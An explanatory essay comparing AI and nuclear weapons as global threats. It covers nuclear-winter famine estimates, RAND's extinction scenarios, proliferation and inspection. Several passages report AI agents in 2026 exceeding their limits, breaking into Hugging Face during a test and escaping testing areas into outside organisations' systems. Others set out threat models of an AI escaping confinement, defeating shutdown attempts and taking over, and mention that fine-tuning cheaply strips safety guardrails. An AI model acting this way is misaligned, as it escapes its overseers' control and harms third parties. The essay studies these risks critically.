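# AI and nuclear weapons as threats to everyone, and whether AI also supplies the defence

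## The comparison and the reply to it

For a quarter of a century, engineers, executives and journalists have compared artificial intelligence (AI) to nuclear weapons, arguing that either could kill people all over the world. The usual reply is that the two differ in how they can protect people. A nuclear weapon protects its owner only through deterrence, the threat of a response that would outweigh what the attacker gains. AI can protect people directly, for example by helping to design a vaccine or by finding the weak spot in a hospital's computers before a criminal does.

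A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, usually defined as at least a tenth, or about 800 million people today. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The gap between them is large, since a war could kill two billion people and leave six billion alive, but people who compare AI with nuclear weapons often switch between the two.

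Both technologies are dual use, meaning usable for peaceful and harmful ends. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations, for example, can enrich it further for bombs. AI is also a general-purpose technology, used across the whole economy like electricity. This matters for the reply because hospitals, banks and software firms can all use AI but have no use for a warhead. Whether AI makes them safer depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed, compared with what the defender spends, in one kind of conflict. The balance may differ between computer break-ins and epidemics.

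The AI systems of late 2026 are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and computer code. Training produces a long list of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Some developers keep the weights secret and sell access to the model, while others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A model that can use a computer can work as an agent, which runs commands, reads the results and tries again, often alongside many copies of itself. Current agents write and repair software, work on hard problems in mathematics and science, and find vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that an attacker can use. They also do things that nobody asked for. In 2026, as Jagannathan recounts in *Why AI should worry us more than nukes* (2026), swarms of agents from the company OpenAI hacked into Hugging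 Face, a platform for the AI community, and models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic got out of their testing areas and into the working systems of three outside organisations.

One worry is about uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools. The other is loss of control, where AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop them. The break-ins of 2026 did not amount to loss of control, since both companies found out what had happened and disclosed it.

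### The comparison since 2000

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, made the comparison at length in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), more than two decades before the current systems existed. He wrote that nuclear weapons had been limited because builders needed raw materials that were in effect unavailable and information that governments guarded closely. He saw no such limit on genetic engineering, robotics or nanotechnology, the building of machines at the scale of molecules. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, so individuals and small groups could do what had once required a state. Machines and organisms that copy themselves could also multiply, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He also thought nuclear work had been easier to police in the years after 1945, because military and civilian work were reasonably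 separable, tests and radioactivity revealed secret programmes, and the research took place in government laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for sale.

Joy thought that molecular "assemblers" would quite likely arrive within twenty years, but nobody has built one. His point about materials fits AI only in part, because training a leading model takes warehouses full of specialised chips, although copying it afterwards takes almost nothing. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) identifies this ease of copying as the difference between AI and nuclear fission. Fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights.

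In August 2014, Elon Musk recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The post was too short to explain how AI would kill people. In 2018 he repeated the claim to an audience in Texas without the word "potentially".

The best-known version of the comparison is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. Its signatories agreed that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of AI wiping out humanity, as it should with nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to whole societies. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories that day. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods that current AI systems use, and the heads of OpenAI,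 Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A few had worked on nuclear risks, among them Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist who has spent decades modelling how smoke from burning cities would affect harvests.

The sentence these people signed is a claim about priorities. It gives no probability or date, and signing it did not require believing that AI would kill in the way a bomb does. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further, putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". A reader can accept the sentence but reject the headline. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said in the release that people needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb existed, and that the world, having cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, should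 put the same effort into reducing the risk from AI. The Center kept the text short to make severe worries easier to voice and to let experts see how many others shared them. So the signatures are good evidence that well-informed people were worried, including people who were building the technology, but not evidence for any particular route to extinction.

Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, answered within weeks that the three dangers were not comparable in scale. In *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb*, Eisikovits (2023) cited almost 7 million deaths from COVID-19 and probably more than 200,000 at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and wrote that AI was nowhere near able to do such damage. He argued that AI systems at the time could not work out the subordinate goals that a large goal requires, and that they had no independent access to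 enough critical infrastructure. The death counts still support him. His argument about planning no longer holds, because agents that break into another company's computers are choosing subordinate goals and pursuing them. The events of 2026 are weaker evidence against his point about infrastructure, since a platform for sharing models is far less critical than a power grid.

Those events brought the comparison back into the press. In September 2026 Jagannathan argued in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard* that AI had become the bigger threat. By his count, six more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since 1945, and Israel is probably a seventh. None has used them, he said, because governments would do so only if they faced annihilation. As evidence of the threat from AI, he cited the rogue agents, the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who accused both companies of gambling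 with people's lives, vanishing jobs, online fraud and the debts of AI firms. Much of that list has no bearing on global catastrophe. Mass unemployment, for example, would be grave but would not kill a tenth of humanity. Eight decades without nuclear war are some evidence that such a war is unlikely in any given year, but they are not evidence of how many people it would kill.

### The reply since 1986

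The reply is older than Joy's essay. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, proposed "active shields", defensive machines that would seek out and destroy dangerous self-copying ones, much as an immune system deals with germs. Joy objected that immune systems sometimes attack the body, and that nothing could prevent such a shield from attacking the living world it was meant to protect. He also thought shields against engineered organisms and robots would come too late, and that developing them would have side effects at least as dangerous as the threats themselves. He proposed "relinquishment" instead, which meant giving up research that is too dangerous, and cited as a precedent the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons.

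Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, replied that October. He agreed about the danger, writing in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil 2000) that a routine laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he disputed the remedy, arguing that if law-abiding researchers gave up whole fields, the work would go underground and terrorists would have a monopoly on the expertise. He accepted narrower prohibitions, such as a rule against nanotechnologists building anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. Otherwise, he relied on oversight, police surveillance and technical "immune" responses.

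Kurzweil used computer viruses as his test case. When they first appeared, people feared that they would destroy computer networks, but the defences developed in response had largely worked. He put the damage at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit that people get from computers. To the objection that computer viruses do not kill anyone, he answered that this helped his case, because people release viruses that don't kill more readily and guard against them less, so the response to a lethal threat would be far more intense. In the Kurzweil Library's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, he said the defences succeeded because the knowledge needed to fight viruses was widely available to responsible people. His ratio is a weak guide to catastrophic risk, however, because it averages yearly damage against yearly benefit, and no earlier average can include a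 global catastrophe. Kurzweil was less confident in the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), where he said that defensive technologies would grow along with the dangers but called the whole thing a race. Later writers proposed trying to win that race through defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect more than they threaten.

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the reply to AI itself. In an online debate in 2019, he argued that if a machine became dangerous, people could build a second one solely to destroy it. With equal computing power, he said, the specialised machine would win, just as a shark or a virus can kill a far cleverer human. The shark example fits his argument poorly, because people kill millions of sharks a year while sharks kill only a handful of people. He has since made the same case about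 human misuse, arguing that people with good aims will have more and better AI than people with bad ones, and that their AI will prevail.

### The two arguments in premises

In a careful form, the comparison runs as follows:

1. AI could bring about a global catastrophe.
2. Many people could cause such a catastrophe, or it could happen by accident.
3. Protection against it is weak.
4. Therefore AI belongs with nuclear weapons among the threats to everyone.

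The reply has a different shape:

1. The capability that helps an attacker also helps defenders.
2. Defenders have more resources than attackers.
3. Therefore the risk need not rise as AI becomes more capable.

The two arguments conflict only over whether protection has to stay weak. Someone who makes the reply can accept that the harm could be global and that many people could cause it. But the reply also needs a further premise, that defenders turn the capability into protection before attackers use it to cause harm. Better tools and more money do not help a defender who gets them after the attack, or who has the remedy but has not yet applied it. Even with that premise, the conclusion is only that the risk need not rise. It may still rise, and it may already be too high.

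Each premise can be tested against evidence. The claim of global harm would be stronger if someone could trace a complete path from an AI system to deaths on that scale, and weaker if every such path included a step that people could easily block. Experiments can partly test whether many people could cause the harm, by giving novices a dangerous task, half of them with AI and half without, and measuring how much the AI helps. The answer also depends on supply, because access to advanced chips might turn out to restrict AI as access to enriched uranium restricts bombs. More cases of AI agents exceeding their limits would support the premise about accidents, especially if their operators tried to halt them and failed. Delays indicate how strong the protection is. One such delay is the patch lag, the time between discovering a software vulnerability and installing the fix on the machines at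 risk.

The reply that AI also supplies the defence is strongest in software, where attackers and defenders look for the same flaws with the same tools. If defenders with AI do not come out ahead even there, the reply is doubtful everywhere. It is harder to support in biology, because making a pathogen and protecting a population from it are different jobs, and a tool may be good at one and of little use for the other. The claim about resources depends on who gets the strongest models first and how soon open-weight models catch up. LeCun's version needs separate evidence that one AI system can reliably catch another that is at least as capable.

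### What an analogy can do

Both sides argue by analogy. Joy draws on the bomb, Drexler on the immune system and Kurzweil on the computer virus. Each argues that because two things share some features, a further feature of one may also belong to the other. This inference is only as strong as the link between the shared features and the further one. The proper use of an analogy is to suggest mechanisms to check. Scarce material slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, so one should ask what, if anything, is scarce in AI. Tests and radioactivity exposed secret bomb programmes, so one should also ask what would expose a secret training run. Joy reasoned this way about raw materials, and his conclusion can be checked without accepting the comparison.

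An analogy cannot prove that the outcome will be the same. Makrehchi finds the resemblance between AI and nuclear technology in their consequences rather than their physics, which is a fair description. But a resemblance in consequences cannot also be evidence for those consequences. Evidence that AI could do irreversible harm on a global scale has to come from how AI systems work and what people do with them. Reassuring analogies have the same limit. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is a good sign for AI only if whatever prevented war would also restrain people who might misuse AI, and fear of retaliation does little to restrain an attacker whom nobody can identify. Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses is limited too, because owners could wipe infected machines and restore them from a backup.

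## How each technology could kill on a global scale

A nuclear war would kill people within minutes through heat, blast and radiation. If current estimates are right, hunger would kill many more over the following two years. AI has no single comparable mechanism, but it could contribute to mass death in several ways. In most of them, the direct cause of death would be something else, such as a virus or a missile.

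### From detonation to famine

Nine states own nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were available for use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Militaries had placed 4,012 with missiles and aircraft, and they kept between 2,100 and 2,200 of those on ballistic missiles at high alert. Outsiders have few official numbers to check these estimates against. The New START treaty, under which the United States and Russia used to declare their deployed forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

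A warhead releases its energy as heat, a shock wave and radiation. The heat burns people and ignites materials kilometres away. The shock wave knocks down buildings and starts more fires. A burst near the ground throws up debris that falls within a day as highly radioactive fallout. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki described burns, flattened streets and radiation sickness. In Hiroshima, separate fires merged into a firestorm. A firestorm sucks in air from all sides and drives a column of hot smoke upwards.

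The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered, describes what could happen if many cities burned at once. The effects depend largely on how high the smoke rises. Rain and settling clear smoke from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but in the stratosphere, above the weather, soot can stay for years and absorb sunlight that would otherwise warm the ground. Land would cool rapidly, rainfall would change within about two weeks, and harvests could fail in countries that took no part in the war.

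Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues (2022) quantified this sequence using models of climate, crops and fisheries. They assumed that people ate all stored food in the first year and that countries stopped trading food. In their smallest scenario, farmland cooled by up to 1.5°C and the main crops yielded 7% fewer calories over the first five years. In the largest, farmland cooled by up to 14.8°C and crop calories fell by around 90% three to four years after the war. The review *Extinction of the human species* cites their estimates that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States.

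The table gives the full range. The first five rows cover wars between India and Pakistan, and the last covers a war between Russia and the United States that draws in other countries. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
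| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Even in the largest war, the explosions kill about 5% of the 6.7 billion people in the model, less than the 10% that usually defines a global catastrophe. Famine raises the total above 10%, even with 16 million tonnes of soot. The case for calling nuclear war a global catastrophe therefore depends largely on the famine caused by soot.

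The death toll also depends on what governments do afterwards. Xia and colleagues calculated that even with 47 million tonnes of soot there would be enough food for everyone, provided that people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. That is unlikely, but it means that many of the deaths in the regional wars would result from hoarding and closed borders as well as from cold. With 150 million tonnes, there would not be enough food however it was shared. The model leaves out greenhouses, hardier crops and foods such as seaweed, which could save lives, as well as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would cause more deaths.

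The National Academies' committee reviewed other people's models rather than running its own, and found the uncertainty greatest at two points, the fires and the human response. Nobody has good data on how much burnable material a modern city contains. Blast waves can put out flames, but they can also leave smouldering rubble that grows into a larger fire. Researchers do not know how much soot rain would remove as the smoke rose, or how much of the smoke would be black carbon, the part that absorbs sunlight best. Most climate models treat soot particles simply, and the predictions for the oceans come from a single model. These uncertainties add up from one step to the next. The committee thought a state was more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it, and the committee's own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. The 4,400 warheads in the last row of the table are more than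 the world now has deployed.

The sharpest dispute is over how high the smoke would rise. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports broad agreement that a large quantity of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet substantially. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly think a war would put that much there, while scientists at the laboratories that design American warheads mostly doubt it. Reisner and colleagues, who are among the doubters, predicted less soot and a milder outcome. Ross suspects that institutional interest plays a part, since severe cooling would make a nuclear first strike suicidal and so weaken the case for the weapons. That may explain who studies what, but it doesn't settle the physical question. Large wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and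 made it rise further. But they produced at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war scenario. A United Nations panel is expected to report on the whole subject in 2027.

### Routes from AI to mass death

*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (*Science*, 2024) names large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control as the main dangers. AI could also help to start a war between states.

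A small group could maliciously use AI to help make a pathogen. To cause a global catastrophe, somebody must want mass death, a model must give them real uplift, they must produce and release the pathogen, and it must spread faster than the response can contain it. There is little evidence of intent. *How AI could put humanity at risk*, published by the Los Angeles Times in September 2026, reported that Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with a proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. The company added that such work could also lead to better vaccines, so the request does not prove that anyone meant harm. Researchers have measured uplift only in tests. COVID-19 showed that a new virus can reach every country and kill millions, but it is still an inference that someone could use AI to build one that kills a tenth of humanity.

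AI could help start a nuclear war with the arsenals that already exist. Militaries would build AI into the systems around their nuclear forces, the AI would mislead or rush the people in charge, they would launch, and the other side would fire back. The first step is already happening. Kristensen and Korda write that AI now contributes to many of the systems that states use to command and communicate with their nuclear forces. They add that analysts assume its main uses are maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, with launch authority, targeting and crisis advice left to people. The later steps are inferred. The book chapter *Military artificial intelligence as contributor to global catastrophic risk* describes six ways that AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons could make escalation more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative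 AI misuse* includes the possibility of a nuclear war provoked by AI monitoring. It also suggests that a race for advanced AI could make rival states see their contest as all or nothing. If such a war happened, the death toll would be the one in the table above, so the AI and nuclear threats overlap and cannot simply be added together.

Loss of control would take the most steps to kill on a global scale. An AI system would have to do something its operators did not want, escape its confinement, obtain money, computers and human helpers, defeat attempts to stop it, and then cause the deaths. The first two steps happened in 2026, when OpenAI models that had been told to carry out difficult cyberattacks as a test went on to break into Hugging Face, which was outside the test. This shows that agents can overstep their limits while doing an assigned task, but not that they have a lasting aim.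 The incident therefore does not establish the claim in Klare's *How AI Could Kill Us All* (2026), which treats it as a sign that advanced AI will pursue its own interests and owe people no loyalty.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* suggests that an AI could steal money by hacking banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and then hire people to help it, though the article calls this speculative. The explanation of why an AI would kill anyone is also theoretical. It rests on reasoning about what a very capable system would do, which nobody has observed at that scale. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a machine with the goal of making paper clips turns the Earth into paper clip factories. It has no malice, but people are in its way. The general argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach without people who might interfere or use up resources.

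According to the Los Angeles Times, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that within months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do billions of dollars of damage. The article also reports that some experts consider this far-fetched. Attacks on electricity or water could certainly kill people, but billions of dollars of damage would be far less than a global catastrophe.

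The slowest route is through weakened institutions. AI produces false or manipulative material, people trust one another and their governments less, governments get worse at handling danger, and a later crisis becomes a catastrophe. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this "decay", a structural failure that makes extinction much more likely without a single great war or a takeover. The first step doesn't need a laboratory test, because fake images and AI-written propaganda are already common. But it is hard to separate AI's effect on political distrust from other causes, and the step from distrust to mass death is pure inference. This is the least specific of the four routes, and therefore the hardest to rule out.

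### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explained its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would. They did not count the death of most of humanity as extinction, because a few thousand survivors might eventually restore the species.

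RAND researchers examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. Their hypothesis held for nuclear war. Even if an AI fired every warhead in the world, people are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Vermeer also expected a nuclear war to produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints" and cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

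Pathogens were harder to dismiss as an extinction risk. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but Vermeer's team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with close to 100% lethality. The AI would then still have to find and kill people in communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, but did not rule it out.

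The team found that speeding up ordinary warming would not be enough to cause human extinction, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the planet uninhabitable. The report called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, but it was unclear what AI would add, since people could make the gases without it.

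In each case the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. Vermeer concluded that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He also thought someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* calls the finding that extinction would be very hard "vastly overconfident". It argues that RAND left out much of the reasoning that worries leading AI scientists, and that the whole dispute depends on which scenarios a person finds plausible. The criticism is partly fair, because RAND's three scenarios are built from known weapons and chemicals and cannot cover what a system more capable than its designers might find. RAND's condition that the AI must aim to cause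 extinction is also less reassuring than it sounds, because on Bostrom's argument an AI could adopt that aim as a means to some harmless-looking goal. Still, RAND wrote down the steps and looked for the ones that fail, which few people on either side have done. It also set a very high standard for an extinction threat. Nuclear war would not meet it, even if it killed five billion people, and *Extinction of the human species* likewise says nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

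### Known physics and changing systems

Engineers can calculate what a nuclear warhead does to a city, and people saw it happen in August 1945. The worst outcomes from AI are forecasts about systems that do not exist yet. This is the main difference between the two cases, but it applies much better to the explosions than to the famine that could follow a nuclear war, because the billions of deaths in the nuclear case are also inferred. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, a study of what people could eat after such a war, points out that there are no empirical data on how severe a nuclear winter would be.

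The evidence for nuclear winter is better than the evidence for loss of control of AI. Cities have burned, wildfire smoke has reached the stratosphere, and volcanic eruptions have cooled the world and ruined harvests, as Tambora's did after 1815. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the size of the effects. With loss of control, it is uncertain whether the later steps can happen at all, and people trying to prevent them would be responding at every stage.

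Warheads also change slowly enough for old studies to stay useful, whereas evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reported that language models were no longer improving as rapidly as they had in 2022 and 2023. By the following summer, agents built on such models were breaking into other companies' systems.

The economist Amar Bhidé makes a more lasting sceptical argument in Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*. He places AI with steam engines, aeroplanes, telephones and vaccines, which developed gradually through the efforts of many people, with no one in command. If AI follows the same pattern, there should be time to notice problems and fix them. This is a good argument against sudden change across the whole economy, but a weaker one against catastrophe, which might need only one capable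 system in the wrong hands. Aeroplanes also developed gradually, and within about forty years of the first flight air forces were using them to destroy cities.

*Today's AI Threat*, an essay published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and Stanford University's security centre, objects to picturing the threat as a sudden strike. It likens AI to nuclear winter, a disruption that spreads through global systems in complicated and uncertain ways, and warns that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous behaviour of the arms race. The comparison fits the harm AI does now through disinformation and polarisation. It is not reassuring, though, because in Xia's largest scenario hunger threatens nearly fifteen times as many people as the explosions kill.

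Other critics attack the way people argue for the danger. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on extreme risks, told the Associated Press (in an article carried by the Los Angeles Times) that the doomsday arguments were science fiction and helped AI companies recruit. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that there is no standard argument for them to answer. They have an interest in the dispute, because they wrote the essay to defend their company, Mechanize, against people who say its work will destroy the world. But they have a point, and Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic over these dangers, has admitted that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey. A claim deserves little confidence if no event could count against it. People who argue for the danger can address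 this by stating the steps in their argument and which observations would disprove them.

People who want action now reply that waiting for proof is unsafe when the harm cannot be undone. Engineers made aircraft and boilers safer by studying the ones that failed, but nobody could apply the lessons of an irreversible loss of control over AI. The Canadian report *AI National Security Scenarios* makes this argument and urges governments to act immediately on the hardest scenarios, even though its findings are preliminary. People already reason this way about nuclear winter, because settling the dispute over soot by experiment would mean burning a hundred cities.

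Knowing that a disaster would be irreversible is not enough to decide how much to give up to prevent it, however. Anyone can imagine an irreversible disaster, and treating every one as urgent would mean forbidding almost everything. Vermeer accepts that AI could cause extinction but opposes shutting it down, because people would lose benefits they care about. The case for precaution is stronger when some of the steps towards disaster have already happened, as with agents that escape their confinement, than when every step is a guess. It is strongest for measures that would be worth taking even if the AI scenario were wrong. Vermeer's list of these includes fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics.

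## Who can obtain each technology, and whether its spread can be stopped

Eighty-one years after the first nuclear test, nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no private group has ever had one. Millions of people use AI models every day, and anyone with a suitable computer can download some of them. Five things explain most of the difference: what materials each technology requires, how easy the finished product is to copy, whether peaceful and harmful uses look different, what inspectors can measure, and who builds it.

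### Materials and copies

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and centrifuges have to raise that share to around 90%. Plutonium forms when uranium is used as reactor fuel, and it then has to be extracted from the spent fuel. Producing either material takes large plants that few states have, and without the material, even someone who knows exactly how a bomb works cannot build one.

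The nearest equivalent to uranium in AI is the advanced chip. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) treats this as the one important similarity that helps people who want to control both technologies. Training a leading model takes many of these chips, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power. But chips are a weaker barrier than uranium. Factories make them in bulk for ordinary commerce, and their owners can reuse them to train other models. Klyman and Piliero say that Nvidia, the leading chip designer, has repeatedly circumvented American export controls. They also note that AI is becoming much cheaper, so the same number of chips can do more each year. The minimum amount of uranium needed for a bomb, by contrast, is fixed by physics.

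The two technologies differ more sharply in how easily they can be copied. A state that has built one warhead needs more material to build a second, whereas copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. A thief who takes the weights also has the finished product, not just a design for it. By contrast, Soviet agents obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium, and their first test came four years after the American one.

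Someone who steals a model's weights still needs hardware to run it. One copy of a large model takes a server with several expensive chips, and thousands of copies working together take a data centre. A small group therefore could not do everything that a large company does with the same weights, but some harms may need only one copy. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Klyman and Piliero point out that people can remove these guardrails cheaply by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on their own examples. A developer cannot recall weights it has published.

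### What inspectors can see

Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between civil and military use. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium and without anyone extracting plutonium from its fuel, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that are meant to keep both out of civil programmes. They overstate the point when they say that neither has a peaceful purpose, since France extracts plutonium from spent fuel to make more fuel for its power stations, and some research reactors have run on bomb-grade uranium. Still, inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. No similar measurement exists for AI, because the same model running on the same chips could help chemists design a drug or help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

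Nuclear material is also easier to detect than AI. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, explain that plutonium, highly enriched uranium and tritium give off distinctive signals, so inspectors can discover secret work from tiny traces. They acknowledge that inspectors failed in Iraq in the late 1980s and did not stop North Korea's weapons programme. They also counted Iran as a success so far, but that judgement now looks wrong, since the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2025.

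Physical measurement can distinguish between very similar weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles, banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that inspectors told them apart with an instrument that measured neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Some researchers study a model's internal workings to try to predict what it will do, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

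Finally, governments built the bomb, while companies are building AI. Klyman and Piliero cite a count of notable models produced in 2023, with 51 from firms and two from governments. In NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026), the Microsoft co-founder said that the American government has many people who understand rockets and nuclear weapons because it helped develop them, but that it is "playing catch-up" on AI. Fujimoto and Benz write that companies competing to be first may give too little weight to national interests. Private ownership makes AI easier to control in one respect, because a company has to obey the courts of the country where it keeps its data centres. But companies want customers, so they have a reason to spread their product as widely as possible, which weapons laboratories never had.

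### Whether the comparison is still useful

People who use the comparison are familiar with these differences. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for articles and reports in English, then checked the references in those she selected. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear technology, strategy or regulation. She excluded works that did not examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI.

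The works in her sample mostly justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, could transform society, are dual use and matter to the balance of power between states. Many also cite the scale of the possible harm. They name much the same differences as those above, and add that AI is progressing quickly and that there is no agreement on its risks like the one that followed Hiroshima.

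Hatz's main finding is that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even where the two technologies differ. The comparison gives researchers a vocabulary for questions such as whether states could deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. It also gives them failures to learn from. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz also reviews, studied how Soviet spies defeated the secrecy of the American bomb programme. He argues that AI developers should not postpone safety work until just before they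 have a powerful system, because secrecy would not keep rivals far enough behind to give them time for it. Hatz also thinks the boldness of the early nuclear proposals makes it easier to discuss equally bold ones for AI.

The review supports these modest claims, which is unsurprising because its sample consists of people who set out to learn something from nuclear history. Some of them concede that there is only one such history and that nobody can rerun it with a different policy. A comparison that helps diplomats think about treaties can still be a poor guide to how dangerous AI is.

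Klyman and Piliero see much the same differences between AI and nuclear weapons, but argue that these matter more than the similarities. They therefore want governments to focus on agreeing rules for how AI is developed and used, instead of trying to restrict who can obtain it. Governments have made such agreements before. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property by hacking, although neither could stop the other from acquiring the means to do so. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres at sea, and Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar rule for AI accidents and for the start of large training runs. They would also require companies to assess a model's risks before releasing it, and hold states responsible for what their companies do, as the Outer Space Treaty does.

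Promises of this kind can work between governments that know who has broken them and can respond, but they would do little about a small group that has downloaded a model. Klyman and Piliero also suggest sharing safety technology with rivals, which has the same problem. Their precedent is the permissive action link, which they say the Americans shared with the Soviet Union. It is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from using a nuclear weapon, and it works partly because the warhead stays in its owner's custody. Someone who has downloaded a model can spend as long as they like looking for a way round its safeguards, and then pass on a copy without them.

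### Gates on small groups

According to *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Gates said in interviews in September 2026 that AI could now help small groups design a pathogen "worse than smallpox", a task that used to take the resources of a state. He told *Meet the Press* that AI was powerful enough to drive events that kill a billion people, and told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, "This makes nuclear weapons look like nothing."

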